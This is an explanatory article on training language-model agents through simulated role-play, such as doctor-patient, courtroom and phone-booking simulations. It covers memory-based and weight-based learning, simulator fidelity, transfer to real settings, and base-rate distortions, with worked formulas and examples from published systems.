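# Language-model simulations as a source of training experience

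## What it means to learn from simulated role-play

Simulated role-play trains a language model on invented encounters. For example, one copy of a model plays a doctor and another plays a patient with a particular illness. The two exchange messages until the doctor commits to a diagnosis, which a program compares with the correct one. If the system has a way to retain what worked, then after thousands of consultations the doctor agent may diagnose better than it did at the start, without ever having dealt with a real patient. Researchers have built similar systems for customer service, negotiation and software work. In all of them, it is an open question how much of the improvement remains when real people, records or programs replace the simulated ones.

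### How a prompt makes a role

A language model takes in a text, computes how probable each possible next fragment is, and picks one. It repeats this to produce a continuation. The result depends on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the *prompt*, the text the model receives. A prompt is enough to give a model a role. If the prompt describes a pharmacist and ends with a customer's question, a probable continuation is the pharmacist's answer. A *role agent* is a language model instructed to act as one participant in a simulation.

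*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated town, Smallville, with 25 characters, all run by the ChatGPT model of the time. Each character started as one paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacy shopkeeper who likes helping people and lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. Software split the paragraph into phrases and stored each one as a memory. When John came across Eddy out walking, the software wrote a prompt containing a summary of John's character, the time, what he had just seen, his memories of Eddy, and the question of what he would say. The model returned a friendly question about Eddy's music composition. The software then gave the same model a second prompt, built from Eddy's memories and the conversation so far, and the model returned Eddy's reply. One model therefore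 wrote both sides of the conversation, using a different prompt for each. The paper notes that saying such characters do things or go places is shorthand and doesn't imply human-like agency. The same is true of simulated doctors and patients.

Training uses differences between the agents' prompts. The patient's prompt can contain a diagnosis that the doctor's prompt lacks, so the doctor agent has to find it through questions and tests. Such facts, fixed before the conversation starts and hidden from the agent being trained, form the *answer key*.

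### Episodes, rewards and what the learner keeps

An *episode* is one run of a simulated case, from the opening to the final decision. The *learner* is the role agent whose performance the training should improve. The *simulator* is everything that responds to the learner during practice: the other role agents, simulated tools such as a laboratory that returns test results, and the rules that link them.

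Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe such arrangements as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At each step $t$ there is a state $s_t$ that the learner cannot see, such as the patient's illness and how far it has progressed. The learner takes an action $a_t$, perhaps a question. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, an observation function gives the probability of what the learner gets to see (a reply, a scan report), and a reward function returns a number $r_t$. The learner has only the history $h_t$ of its observations, actions and rewards to go on. Its *policy*, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, is the probability of each action given that history, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

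$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

The *judge* is the component that scores an episode. For a diagnosis, it can be a rule that compares the learner's decision with the answer key and returns 1 or 0. Bedside manner has no answer key, so designers can have another language model read the transcript and score it, which makes that model's judgment the reward.

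A learner retains a lesson from an episode only if something stores it. Training can adjust the model's weights so that the actions in high-reward episodes become more probable. This change affects every later conversation, and nobody can tell what the model learned by inspecting the weights. Alternatively, the weights can stay fixed while the lessons are stored as text. An *experience memory* holds past cases and written rules, and when a new case arrives, software selects the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The doctors in Agent Hospital, a simulated hospital whose patients and staff are all role agents, use this kind of memory. Smallville's characters used a related mechanism. For each memory, the software added up three scores: how recently the character had last used it, how important the model had rated it on a scale of 1 to 10, and how closely its text resembled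 the current situation. The software then added the highest-scoring memories to the prompt.

People can read, correct and delete notes. But a note affects the model only when it is in the prompt, and Park and colleagues count failure to retrieve the right memory among their characters' most common errors. Whether storing notes counts as learning depends partly on how the policy is defined. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the policy as depending on both the model and its context, so a new note changes the policy just as new weights do. Li and colleagues equate the policy with the weights, which would make a stored note another input. The practical difference between notes and new weights is that removing the notes leaves the original model.

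### Why not practise on real people

Li and colleagues give cost, danger and privacy as reasons for using simulations, with the example of a self-driving system that learns by steering a real car on real roads. They add that real situations do not repeat. Once a patient has had the wrong drug, the learner cannot go back and try the other one.

Rare cases are another reason to use simulation. If an illness turns up once in 10,000 consultations, a doctor who sees 25 people a day would meet it about once in 400 working days, while a simulator can produce a hundred cases overnight. However, there are also very few real cases to check the simulated ones against.

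Archives of real conversations avoid some of these problems because the risk and expense are already in the past. But an archive can't show how a person would have replied if the learner had said something different. Its difficulty is also fixed. Li and colleagues point out that material too advanced for a model can make training unstable, while material that has become too easy stops producing gains. A simulator's designers can make the cases harder as the learner improves.

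### The simulated callers of the 2000s

Engineers who built telephone booking systems had too few recorded dialogues to work with long before language models could hold a conversation. User simulation began as a way to test such systems before release, and since the late 1990s engineers have also used it to optimise them, according to *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) reports that one research group was working with around $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states, while a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues. To make up for the shortage, engineers first fitted a statistical model of the caller to the recordings they had, to predict what a person would answer at a given point. The booking system then learned by trial and error against this model, over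 as many simulated calls as it needed, and could try strategies that appeared in no recording.

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, examined how much the outcome depends on the simulated caller. They fitted three user models to 697 recorded dialogues between people and four travel-booking systems. The simplest, a bigram model, picked the caller's response according to how often each response had followed the system's latest action in the recordings. The most elaborate, the Pietquin model, also represented the caller's goal, memory and satisfaction. The learner had to obtain and confirm a flight's origin, destination, date and time. It lost one point for each action and gained 20 for a completed booking, so a booking that took six actions scored 14 points before discounting. The learner practised for 100,000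 rounds against each model.

The researchers scored the test on a finer scale, with 25 points for each item filled, another 25 for each item confirmed, and one point off per action, so the maximum score was just under 200. The policy that had practised on the bigram caller scored 129.9 against that caller. The best of the four hand-designed systems scored 108.2, so the learned policy looked about 20% better. The learned policy scored 62.9 against the Pietquin caller.

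The cause was a habit that worked with only one caller. In many states the policy only confirmed an item in passing, without asking a question. The bigram caller tended to respond anyway, because the bigram model could not learn that such a remark on its own need not draw a reply. The Pietquin caller usually did not respond, so the policy wasted many turns. Policies trained on the two more sophisticated models transferred much more safely and still did well with the bigram caller.

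The learned policies were tested only on simulators, never with real callers. The 129.9 therefore comes from simulated calls, while the 108.2 comes from calls with real people. As a partial substitute for a test with real callers, the researchers checked whether 643 of the recorded dialogues had gone better when they resembled a learned policy. The correlations were weak but in the expected order, at 0.28 for the Pietquin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy.

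None of the three simulators represented how real callers would react to being asked for many items at once, and because all three shared this fault, cross-testing between them could not have exposed it. Real callers are unlikely to answer so many questions together, and more of them would probably hang up. Every learned policy opened by requesting all four items at once. On average, the learned policies requested more than 90% of the missing items in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-designed systems. Schatzmann and colleagues attribute part of the high scores to simulated callers being too cooperative.

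The value of any simulated practice depends on two quantities, both of which appear on a small scale in these experiments. *Fidelity* is how closely the simulator's behaviour matches that of the people or systems it stands for. *Transfer* is how much of a gain made in simulation remains when the learner is tested outside it.

### Exact rules and modelled people

The most famous success of simulated practice is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing only against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it trained. The best version so far played both sides of the training games, and a newly trained version replaced it only if it won by a margin of 55%. The paper also describes AlphaZero, a more general successor that started from random play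 in chess, shogi and Go. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero knew the rules perfectly and used them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result.

Practising on simulated patients may not teach a doctor agent as reliably as practice games teach a Go program. A stone placed in a practice game captures exactly what it would capture in a match against a person. Even if the practice opponent plays badly, its moves are still legal, and the final score is correct whatever either side computed. The opponent also improves along with the learner, so a trick that works only against weak play tends to stop working.

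A simulated patient gives the answers that a model's weights and prompt make probable, which may not be what a real patient would say. When asked about chest pain, it may give the textbook description rather than the vague or contradictory answer a frightened person would give. The transition and observation functions of the decision process are therefore estimates, and so is the reward if a model also writes the case or scores the outcome. Training the doctor agent to handle the simulated patient better does not make the patient more accurate.

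AlphaGo Zero played both sides of each game, but the rules of Go determined the result, and no error in its network could change them. The rules were an *external check*, a source of correction whose errors do not stem from the learner's own. In a *closed loop*, the same model or copies of it supply the cases, the answers and the grades, so a mistake can be repeated without being corrected. The best-known example of where this can lead is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output deteriorate.

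Li and colleagues distinguish symbolic environments, which run on explicit rules or code, from neural ones, in which a network produces the response. Many simulators combine the two. A simulated service desk, for example, can have an order database that behaves exactly like a real one and a customer whose replies are entirely a network's guesses. A model that practices there may learn to handle refunds much more reliably than it learns to handle people.

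Better language models make the guess more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate. Park and colleagues had 100 evaluators watch replays of characters' lives in Smallville and rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full system came first with a rating of 29.89, ahead of crowd workers who wrote answers in character (22.95) and a version without access to its memories (21.21). The crowd workers were a basic standard, not experts, but the result is still striking for characters that each began as one paragraph. The ratings don't measure accuracy, because there is no real John Lin to compare the character with. The characters also added made-up details to their memories and spoke too formally, which Park and colleagues attribute to the underlying model's training. Formal speech is a minor flaw in a game, but a doctor agent that practises on patients who all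 speak in tidy, complete sentences may be poorly prepared for patients who don't.

### Synthetic text, debate and social simulation

A language model can write both sides of a consultation in one pass. The transcript may look just like the record of an episode, and another model may learn from it, but no learner acted in it. In an episode, a different question from the learner would have drawn a different reply. Gao and colleagues draw a similar boundary by excluding pipelines, such as standard distillation (training one model on another's output), where the data don't depend on what the agent itself has done.

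Simulated practice also differs from debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. Debaters typically don't play people with private facts or wishes. Debate can improve the answer to that question, but it doesn't change how the models handle the next one unless someone stores the discussion or trains on it. Gao and colleagues count a process as self-evolution only if it makes a lasting change to the policy, which debate alone doesn't do.

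Social simulation is closer to learning from role-play, since it uses the same role agents. Park and colleagues mention work that replicated existing social-science studies and political surveys with language models, and they list testing social theories as one use of simulated people. The aim there is for the researcher to learn something, rather than for a model to improve. Both uses need fidelity, but errors affect them differently. A simulated voter who is too agreeable biases a survey result, whereas training with a customer who is too agreeable rewards the learner for relying on that agreeableness. Further training then strengthens the reliance, as it did with the callers who would answer four questions at once.

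## How a simulated hospital produces cases and stores experience

Researchers at Tsinghua University built Agent Hospital to find out whether a doctor agent could learn to treat illness by practising on simulated patients. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital with 14 doctors, four nurses and a population of residents who fall ill at random. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 plays all of them. A sick resident goes to a triage nurse, who picks a department, and then registers, sees a doctor, has a test, collects any medicine and goes home to recover or get worse. Most of this process plays no part in the doctor agent's learning. The agent practises three decisions: which test to order, which disease the patient has, and whether to treat it as mild, moderate or severe.

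### From the disease to the patient

The software first chooses a disease and a severity, then gives the model reference material on that disease and has it write a matching patient, with a name, age, medical history, symptoms and a full set of test results. In the original version, the material came from an infectious disease textbook and covered eight respiratory illnesses, from the common cold to COVID-19. The January 2025 revision uses the online health encyclopedia of Baidu, a Chinese technology company. The model writes the test results before the consultation starts, so when the doctor agent orders a chest X-ray, the software looks up the result.

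The disease, its severity and the list of suitable tests make up the answer key. The doctor agent can find out the rest by asking the patient about symptoms and ordering a test, though the original version allowed only one test per patient. Every decision is multiple choice, with 16 tests, eight diseases and three treatment levels. If the diagnosis is wrong, the treatment is marked wrong too. This format makes the decisions easy to grade, but it also makes the job easier than a real doctor's, because a real doctor doesn't get a list of eight diseases that is certain to include the right one.

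The answer key is correct by definition because the software chose the disease, but the patient that the model writes may not fit it. Li and colleagues print one complete record, for a 42-year-old named Kenneth Morgan who has diabetes and chronic lung disease. According to the key, he has severe acute nasopharyngitis, the medical name for a common cold. The model also gave him a complete loss of smell and taste, cloudy patches in both lungs on a chest scan, and a positive nucleic acid test for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A real doctor would diagnose COVID-19, but the simulation would count that answer as wrong, and the doctor agent would have to write itself a rule explaining why.

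The Tsinghua group had people check information by hand while assembling the data, so human reviewers can miss a contradiction like this one. In the revised version, a quality-control agent checks the records. It could probably catch a common cold diagnosis paired with a positive COVID-19 test. It is less likely to catch mistakes that the writing model makes consistently if the checker's model makes them too.

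### The MedAgent-Zero algorithm

The doctor agent learns by a method named MedAgent-Zero, after AlphaGo Zero, because nobody labels the training cases by hand. All the learning goes into an experience memory with two parts: a case base of patients the agent got right, and an experience base of rules it wrote after getting patients wrong. Both start out empty. For each decision about a new patient, the software goes through these steps:

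1. *Retrieve.* Find the three stored cases and the three stored rules that most resemble the new patient. Have the model judge whether each rule would help, and drop the ones that wouldn't.
2. *Decide.* Give the doctor agent the patient's details, the retrieved text and the list of options. The agent writes out its reasoning and picks an answer.
3. *Compare.* Check the answer against the key.
4. *Store a success.* If the answer is right, add the patient's details, the reasoning and the answer to the case base.
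5. *Write a rule after a failure.* If the answer is wrong, show the model the case, its own answer and the correct one, and ask for a principle that would help with similar patients.
6. *Test the rule.* Add the rule to the original question and ask the doctor agent again.
7. *Keep or discard.* If the agent now answers correctly, the rule goes into the experience base. Otherwise the software throws it away.

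To measure resemblance, a separate model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The software then compares two vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Each of the three decisions has its own stores. When the agent is choosing a test, the software looks for earlier patients with similar symptoms, and when the agent is making a diagnosis, it compares test results as well.

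*Agent Hospital* describes a patient who has had an uncomfortable throat, a dry cough and a dry mouth for two weeks. The doctor agent got all three decisions wrong without any stored text, but got them all right with both stores available. For the diagnosis, the software found a rule based on an earlier mistake, in which the agent had answered acute nasopharyngitis although the blood test pointed to a bacterial infection and so fitted chronic bronchitis better. The three most similar patients on file also had chronic bronchitis, and the agent gave that diagnosis, which matched the answer key.

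Doctors normally diagnose chronic bronchitis only when a cough has brought up phlegm for at least three months a year, two years in a row. A two-week dry cough is far too short and brings up no phlegm. The agent had learned which patients this simulator labels "chronic bronchitis", and it would probably misdiagnose a real patient with the same complaint.

The test in step 6 can't catch this kind of error, because it is graded with the same answer key that contains the error. The test is also lenient because the model writes the rule after seeing the correct answer, and in the original version the software tries the rule on the same patient. A rule that simply names the right disease, as the bronchitis rule does, will pass. Trying each rule on several other patients would be stricter.

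Some failures don't produce a usable rule, and Li and colleagues found that rules accumulated more slowly than wrong answers. They also found that as the agent's memory grew, its accuracy on real examination questions dipped between 2,000 and 4,000 simulated patients before rising again, possibly because it had picked up some unhelpful rules. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that spurious associations can pollute an agent's memory. A person could easily delete the bronchitis rule, but they would have to notice it first.

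The doctor agent learns from multiple-choice questions as well as from patients. Li and colleagues collected about nine million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a medical news website and the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference, and had a model turn the text into questions. The agent answers them outside working hours, with no patient involved, and its correct answers go into a second case base.

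For the test on real examination questions, the researchers took the example cases from the documents and only the rules from the simulated patients. They reasoned that the documents match reality well, while simulated patients supply an unlimited number of more specific lessons. The agent's examination scores therefore reflect the combined effect of both sources.

### Why writing a case is easier than diagnosing one

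GPT-3.5 generates the simulated patients and also runs the doctor agent that treats them. The doctor agent can still learn from these cases, to the extent that it does, because generating a patient and treating one are not equally hard.

Let $D$ be a disease and $F$ a set of findings, such as a fever and a particular blood result. To write a case, the model needs some idea of $P(F \mid D)$, the probability of those findings in a person who has the disease. A textbook entry on influenza describes this more or less directly. To diagnose, the doctor agent needs $P(D \mid F)$, the probability of the disease in a person who has the findings. Bayes' theorem connects them:

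$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{\sum_{D'} P(F \mid D')\,P(D')}.$$

The sum in the denominator covers every disease that could be responsible. To diagnose a patient with a cough, a doctor therefore has to know how common each possible disease is and how often it causes such a cough. Writing a case is easier, because a writer who has already chosen influenza needs only the entry on influenza.

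The simulator chooses a disease and then writes the findings, which is easier than inferring the disease from the findings. Every patient therefore has a known diagnosis without extra work. After a few thousand patients, the software can handle a new one by looking up earlier patients with similar findings and showing the agent their diagnoses. Nobody has to calculate the sum in Bayes' theorem, because the mix of patients in the case base takes its place.

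The early results are consistent with this explanation. Before any training, GPT-3.5 diagnosed fewer than 40% of the test patients correctly, although the same model had written them, and it improved rapidly with practice. Another possible explanation is that the model describes its influenza patients with the same few symptoms in much the same words, and the agent learned to recognise the wording. Tests on patients from the same simulator can't distinguish between the two explanations.

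Practice on simulated patients mainly reorganises knowledge that the model or its reference text already contained. For example, old people with pneumonia sometimes have no fever. If the reference text omits this and the model doesn't include it when generating cases, the simulated pneumonia patients will all have fevers, however many are generated, and the doctor agent will learn to rely too heavily on fever.

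Within those limits, Li and colleagues make a good case for the method. The supply of patients is unlimited, and their agent can see 10,000 in days, which would take a human doctor about two years at 100 a week. Designers can also generate more patients with any disease, severity or age that the agent needs to practise on. And the agent always finds out whether it was right. Doctors in real clinics often don't, because a patient who never comes back may have recovered or gone to another doctor. Even when they do find out, it can take weeks.

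### When the simulator makes every disease equally common

Because the designers control the patients, they have to decide how common each disease should be, and they risk choosing frequencies that don't match those in real life. In the original Agent Hospital, the 10,000 training patients were spread almost evenly over the eight diseases, with 1,248 to 1,253 each. Mild, moderate and severe cases were also equally common. Outside the simulation, a mild cold is far more common than a severe case of COVID-19.

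A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a finding occurs in 80% of patients with disease A and 20% of patients with disease B, and that those are the only two possibilities. A simulator produces 1,000 patients with each. The finding turns up in 800 patients with A and 200 with B, so a patient who has it has A with probability

$$\frac{800}{800 + 200} = 0.80.$$

Now suppose that in the real population B is 20 times as common as A. Among 2,100 real patients, 100 have A and 2,000 have B. The finding turns up in 80 of the patients with A and 400 of the patients with B, so the probability is

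$$\frac{80}{80 + 400} \approx 0.17.$$

Both diseases caused the finding as often in the simulator as they really do, but an agent that learned from it would still be wrong about five out of every six real patients it diagnosed with A. Training on more simulated patients would only make the agent surer of the 0.80.

Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. An agent that answers A when it sees the finding and B when it doesn't correctly diagnoses about 80% of the patients with each disease, so it scores about 80% on both the simulated and the real patients, despite their different mix of diseases. Someone comparing the two scores would conclude that the skill had transferred perfectly. However, an agent that always answered B would correctly diagnose about 95% of the real patients, but it would never find A. If A were dangerous, a sensible doctor might well test for it at a probability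 of 0.17, but the doctor would need to know that probability to make the decision.

The error is easy to correct if someone knows the true frequencies. Each probability learned in simulation has to be multiplied by the ratio of the disease's real frequency to its simulated frequency,

$$P_{\text{real}}(D \mid F) \propto P_{\text{sim}}(D \mid F)\,\frac{P_{\text{real}}(D)}{P_{\text{sim}}(D)},$$

and then rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In the example this turns 0.80 back into 0.17. The designers could also generate patients at realistic rates from the start, but then the agent would hardly ever see a rare disease, and practice with rare diseases is one of the main attractions of simulation. Either way, the frequencies have to come from real records, and they differ between clinics and seasons. Li and colleagues list a mix of diseases that changes over time among their plans.

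Correcting the frequencies of diseases doesn't correct the frequencies of findings, which are also uncertain. The original version's reference entry on COVID-19 lists a dry throat, a runny nose, septic shock and multiple organ failure without giving the frequency of each. The example supplied figures of 80% and 20%, but in a simulator like this one, the frequencies depend on what the model tends to write.

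### A courtroom without an answer key

Whether a patient has influenza is a matter of fact, but many skills, such as arguing a case in court, have no correct answer of that kind. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a Chinese civil court in which two lawyer agents argue against each other before a judge agent. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays every role. The lawyers argued 1,000 cases in seven days, taking the side of the plaintiff or the defendant at random.

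In each trial, the judge agent sums up the points in dispute, the lawyers argue them over several rounds, and the judge gives a verdict. Both lawyers then review the transcript and update three stores of text, which hold legal provisions, lessons about strategy, and summaries of past cases. During the review, each lawyer rates how relevant and persuasive its own legal arguments were. It also looks at what the opponent did well, so a good argument from one side can end up in the other side's memory.

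This resembles MedAgent-Zero without its third step. The doctor agent stores a case only if its answer matches the answer key, and keeps a rule only if the rule leads to the right answer. The lawyers update their memories after every trial, and no step in the published algorithm depends on who won. Instead of an answer key, the same model produces the lawyers' opinions of themselves, the opponent's arguments, and the judge's verdict, which is part of the record that the lawyers review.

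The verdict is the most obvious substitute for an answer key, but an example from Chen and colleagues suggests that it is a poor one. In the example, a shipping agent released cargo without permission. When the trained lawyer represented the plaintiff, the judge agent awarded 27,509.40 US dollars in compensation plus costs. When the trained lawyer represented the defendant in the same case, the judge dismissed every claim. The researchers take this as evidence of balanced ability, but it also shows that the verdict depended on the lawyer rather than the facts. Good lawyers do sway real judges, but a verdict that changes with the side the learner represents doesn't show whether the learner's argument was sound.

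A more basic problem is that the same transcripts attribute the plaintiff's duty to provide evidence to three different articles of China's Civil Procedure Law (60, 67 and 200). In one trial, the trained lawyer cited Article 200 and the judge then cited it too. Anyone with a copy of the law could quickly check these citations, but the algorithm never compares the lawyers' stored legal provisions with the actual text. The provisions come from what the lawyers and the model bring up in connection with the trials, so if a false citation goes unchallenged in court, both lawyers may store it as law.

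Chen and colleagues could have used real court rulings as an outside standard. They took their cases from published civil judgments, which include the court's decision, but fed only the complaints and defence statements into the simulation. The rulings would have been an imperfect standard, because judges make mistakes and a lawyer can argue a hopeless case well and still lose. But a real ruling would have stayed the same whichever side the trained lawyer was on.

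The lawyers may still have learned something. In the cargo case, the plaintiff also asked for 5,000 yuan in travel expenses. The defence objected that there were no receipts, and the judge rejected the claim for lack of documents. An opponent's objection can teach a lawyer the useful lesson of bringing receipts, even if nobody knows who should have won the case. Adversarial practice is well suited to exposing such gaps because the opponent has a reason to look for them.

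The researchers tested the trained model on 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom situations, which GPT-4o-mini drafted and senior lawyers corrected. The untrained model answered 65 correctly and the trained one 80. A version that could look up material in the case database, but had never argued a case, answered 72. Look-up without role-play therefore produced about half of the improvement, and the remaining eight questions could be due to luck. Lawyers from a law firm also compared the agents in 40 cases, and rated the trained agent's professional knowledge above that of the look-up version 70% of the time. Their ratings are better evidence than the simulated verdicts because these lawyers had no part in the training.

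### Training the patient as well as the doctor

In Agent Hospital only the doctor agents learn. EvoPatient, a system from Zhejiang University and several partners, trains both doctor and patient agents, but its main purpose is to train the patient. Medical schools hire people to act out illnesses so that students can practise on them, and Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, wanted a language model that could do this job. The main difficulty is that when a doctor says "Please tell me your medical condition", an untrained patient agent often recites its file, so the student learns nothing about taking a history.

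The cases come from real medical records, so the patient agent's answers can be compared with a fixed source. During training, doctor agents question the patient agent for up to ten turns, and they use half of the questions to try to get it to reveal more than it should. When an answer passes a quality check, the software stores it with the question, the relevant part of the record and the instructions that applied. Good sequences of questions go into a separate library for the doctor agents, which can also call in doctor agents from other specialties. As with MedAgent-Zero, no weights change. Training stops when six cases in a row have added nothing new, and about 200 cases were enough.

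Du and colleagues scored the patient agent on how faithful it was to the record and the role, and on how well it resisted giving information away. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.94 for resistance, compared with 0.74 and 0.82 for a model that had only been shown two examples. Training with doctor agents that improved and consulted one another raised the patient agent's overall score from 0.79 to 0.86. A patient agent that trained with a commercial model with specialist medical training scored only 0.69, lower than one that trained with the plain doctor agents. The researchers attribute this to such a model asking much the same questions in every case, which gives the patient agent little variety to learn from.

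Du and colleagues also tried filling the patient agent's library with 1,000 exchanges from existing doctor-patient dialogues instead of the agents' own. This patient scored 0.73, well below the one that had learned from simulation. But agents score well by following the rules of a teaching exercise, which real patients don't follow. Du and colleagues concede that their agents can respond like patients without genuinely behaving like them.

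## How simulated episodes change the model itself

The doctor agents in Agent Hospital kept the same weights throughout training, because the software stored what they learned as text. Other systems use simulated episodes to change the weights, so that the model behaves differently even without notes in its prompt. The two main methods are fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce transcripts of good episodes, and reinforcement learning, which has the model act in new episodes, scores them, and makes the replies from high-scoring episodes more probable.

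### Fine-tuning on selected transcripts

Fine-tuning turns a transcript into a set of prediction exercises. Software cuts the conversation off just before one of the doctor's replies, and the model computes how probable the reply that actually followed was. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of selected transcripts, $h$ the conversation so far and $a$ the reply, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

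$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(h,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h).$$

A reply with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and a reply with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. Training lowers the total by making the recorded replies more probable. The formula has no term for how the episode ended, so a transcript in which the doctor misses a heart attack counts as much as one in which the doctor finds it. What the model learns depends on which transcripts are used for training.

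AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google presented in January 2024, learned from simulated consultations. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024) describes how one model played every part. For each disease, a web search supplied 60 passages about who gets it, its symptoms and its treatment, and the model used the relevant ones to write a description of a patient. The patient agent received this description and an instruction to answer honestly. The doctor agent knew nothing about the patient and could ask at most two questions at a time. A moderator decided when the conversation was over. A critic, which knew the diagnosis, then commented on the doctor's manner and accuracy, any repeated questions, and whether it had worked towards the right disease.

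In the inner loop, the doctor agent restarted the consultation with the same patient twice, each time with access to the criticism and the earlier conversation. In the outer loop, the improved dialogues became part of the training data, and the fine-tuned model played every role in the next round. Each round produced 11,686 dialogues about 5,230 conditions, with four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. The rarer conditions made up 79% of the simulated consultations, far more than in any ordinary clinic.

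The researchers used about three of the doctor's turns and three of the patient's from each dialogue as exercises, which made roughly 70,000 exercises per round. Because AMIE also trained on the patient's turns, the simulated patient changed each round along with the doctor.

Because the critic knows the diagnosis, its hints can lead the model to learn bad habits as well as good ones. Suppose a patient mentions only a fever, and the critic says the doctor should have asked about foreign travel because the patient has malaria. On the next attempt, the doctor agent asks about travel straight away. The exercise contains the fever and the question but not the critic's hint, so the model learns to ask feverish patients about travel, which is a good habit. But the doctor agent could also have used the hint to announce malaria at once, and then the model would learn to guess.

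A large training set partly protects against this. If fifty patients open with the same complaint but each has a different disease, a guess that suits one of them makes up only a fiftieth of the replies after that opening, so the model will learn to give it a probability of about 2%.

AMIE learned from examination questions and transcripts of 89,027 real visits to American doctors, as well as from its own simulated dialogues. The real visits averaged about 150 turns, compared with 21 in the simulated dialogues. Tu and colleagues added simulated dialogues because the real transcripts covered too few conditions and were full of slang, sarcasm and interruptions. The second reason is also an argument for using real transcripts, since a doctor agent will meet slang and interruptions in practice.

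The evidence that the inner loop improved the dialogues comes from AMIE's own ratings. AMIE rated 1,142 dialogues before and after revision and gave the revised ones higher marks on average. Tu and colleagues had found that AMIE's ratings agreed with those of specialist physicians about as well as two specialists agreed with each other. However, each pair in that comparison consisted of one conversation by AMIE and one by a human physician, which probably differ more than two drafts by AMIE. The main trial, in which actors played the patients, compared AMIE with physicians rather than with a version trained without simulated consultations, so it can't show how much those consultations contributed.

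### Reinforcement learning on whole episodes

Fine-tuning on good transcripts ignores the bad ones and treats each reply as a separate exercise. Good transcripts do show when a doctor stopped taking a history and started investigating, so Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) slightly overstate the problem in *ResidencyRL* by arguing that such training cannot teach a doctor agent this timing. But the formula above gives moving on too early no greater penalty than a clumsy greeting, even if it leads to a missed diagnosis.

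Reinforcement learning scores the episode as a whole. If $x$ is a case, $\tau$ an episode that the learner produces with it, and $R(\tau)$ the score, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

the average score of the learner's own episodes. To decide which replies should become more probable, many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The learner attempts the same case $G$ times. The software then works out each attempt's *advantage*, which is how far its score $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

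$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

One of the practice patients in *ResidencyRL* is Wendi, a 33-year-old with mildly high blood pressure whose lips have swollen overnight. She is polite but says very little. If the doctor asks what medicines she takes, she mentions a blood pressure pill, and she names it only if the doctor asks for the name. The name matters because ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, can cause this kind of swelling. Suppose that Wendi takes one, that the learner sees her four times, and that the judge gives 1 point for blaming the pill and 0 for anything else. With invented results, the group might look like this:

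| Episode | Asks about new foods | Asks for the pill's name | Diagnosis | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Drug reaction | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Drug reaction | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Food allergy | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | No | No | Food allergy | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The learner asked for the pill's name only in the successful episodes, so the update makes that question more likely and moving on without it less likely. It asked about new foods once in a success and once in a failure, so these two effects roughly cancel. Wendi's replies don't enter the calculation, because the update is meant to change the doctor, not the patient.

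GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let $\rho$ be a reply's new probability divided by its old one. Treating each reply as a single action, training maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If the learner used to ask for the pill's name half the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the first term stops growing once the probability reaches 0.6. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Real implementations apply the same calculation to each fragment of a reply.

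Every reply in an episode gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. If the doctor in episode 2 had also told Wendi to ignore any trouble breathing, the update would have made this dangerous advice more likely too. A more detailed score can prevent this. The judge in *ResidencyRL* scores six aspects of the consultation and subtracts points for safety errors.

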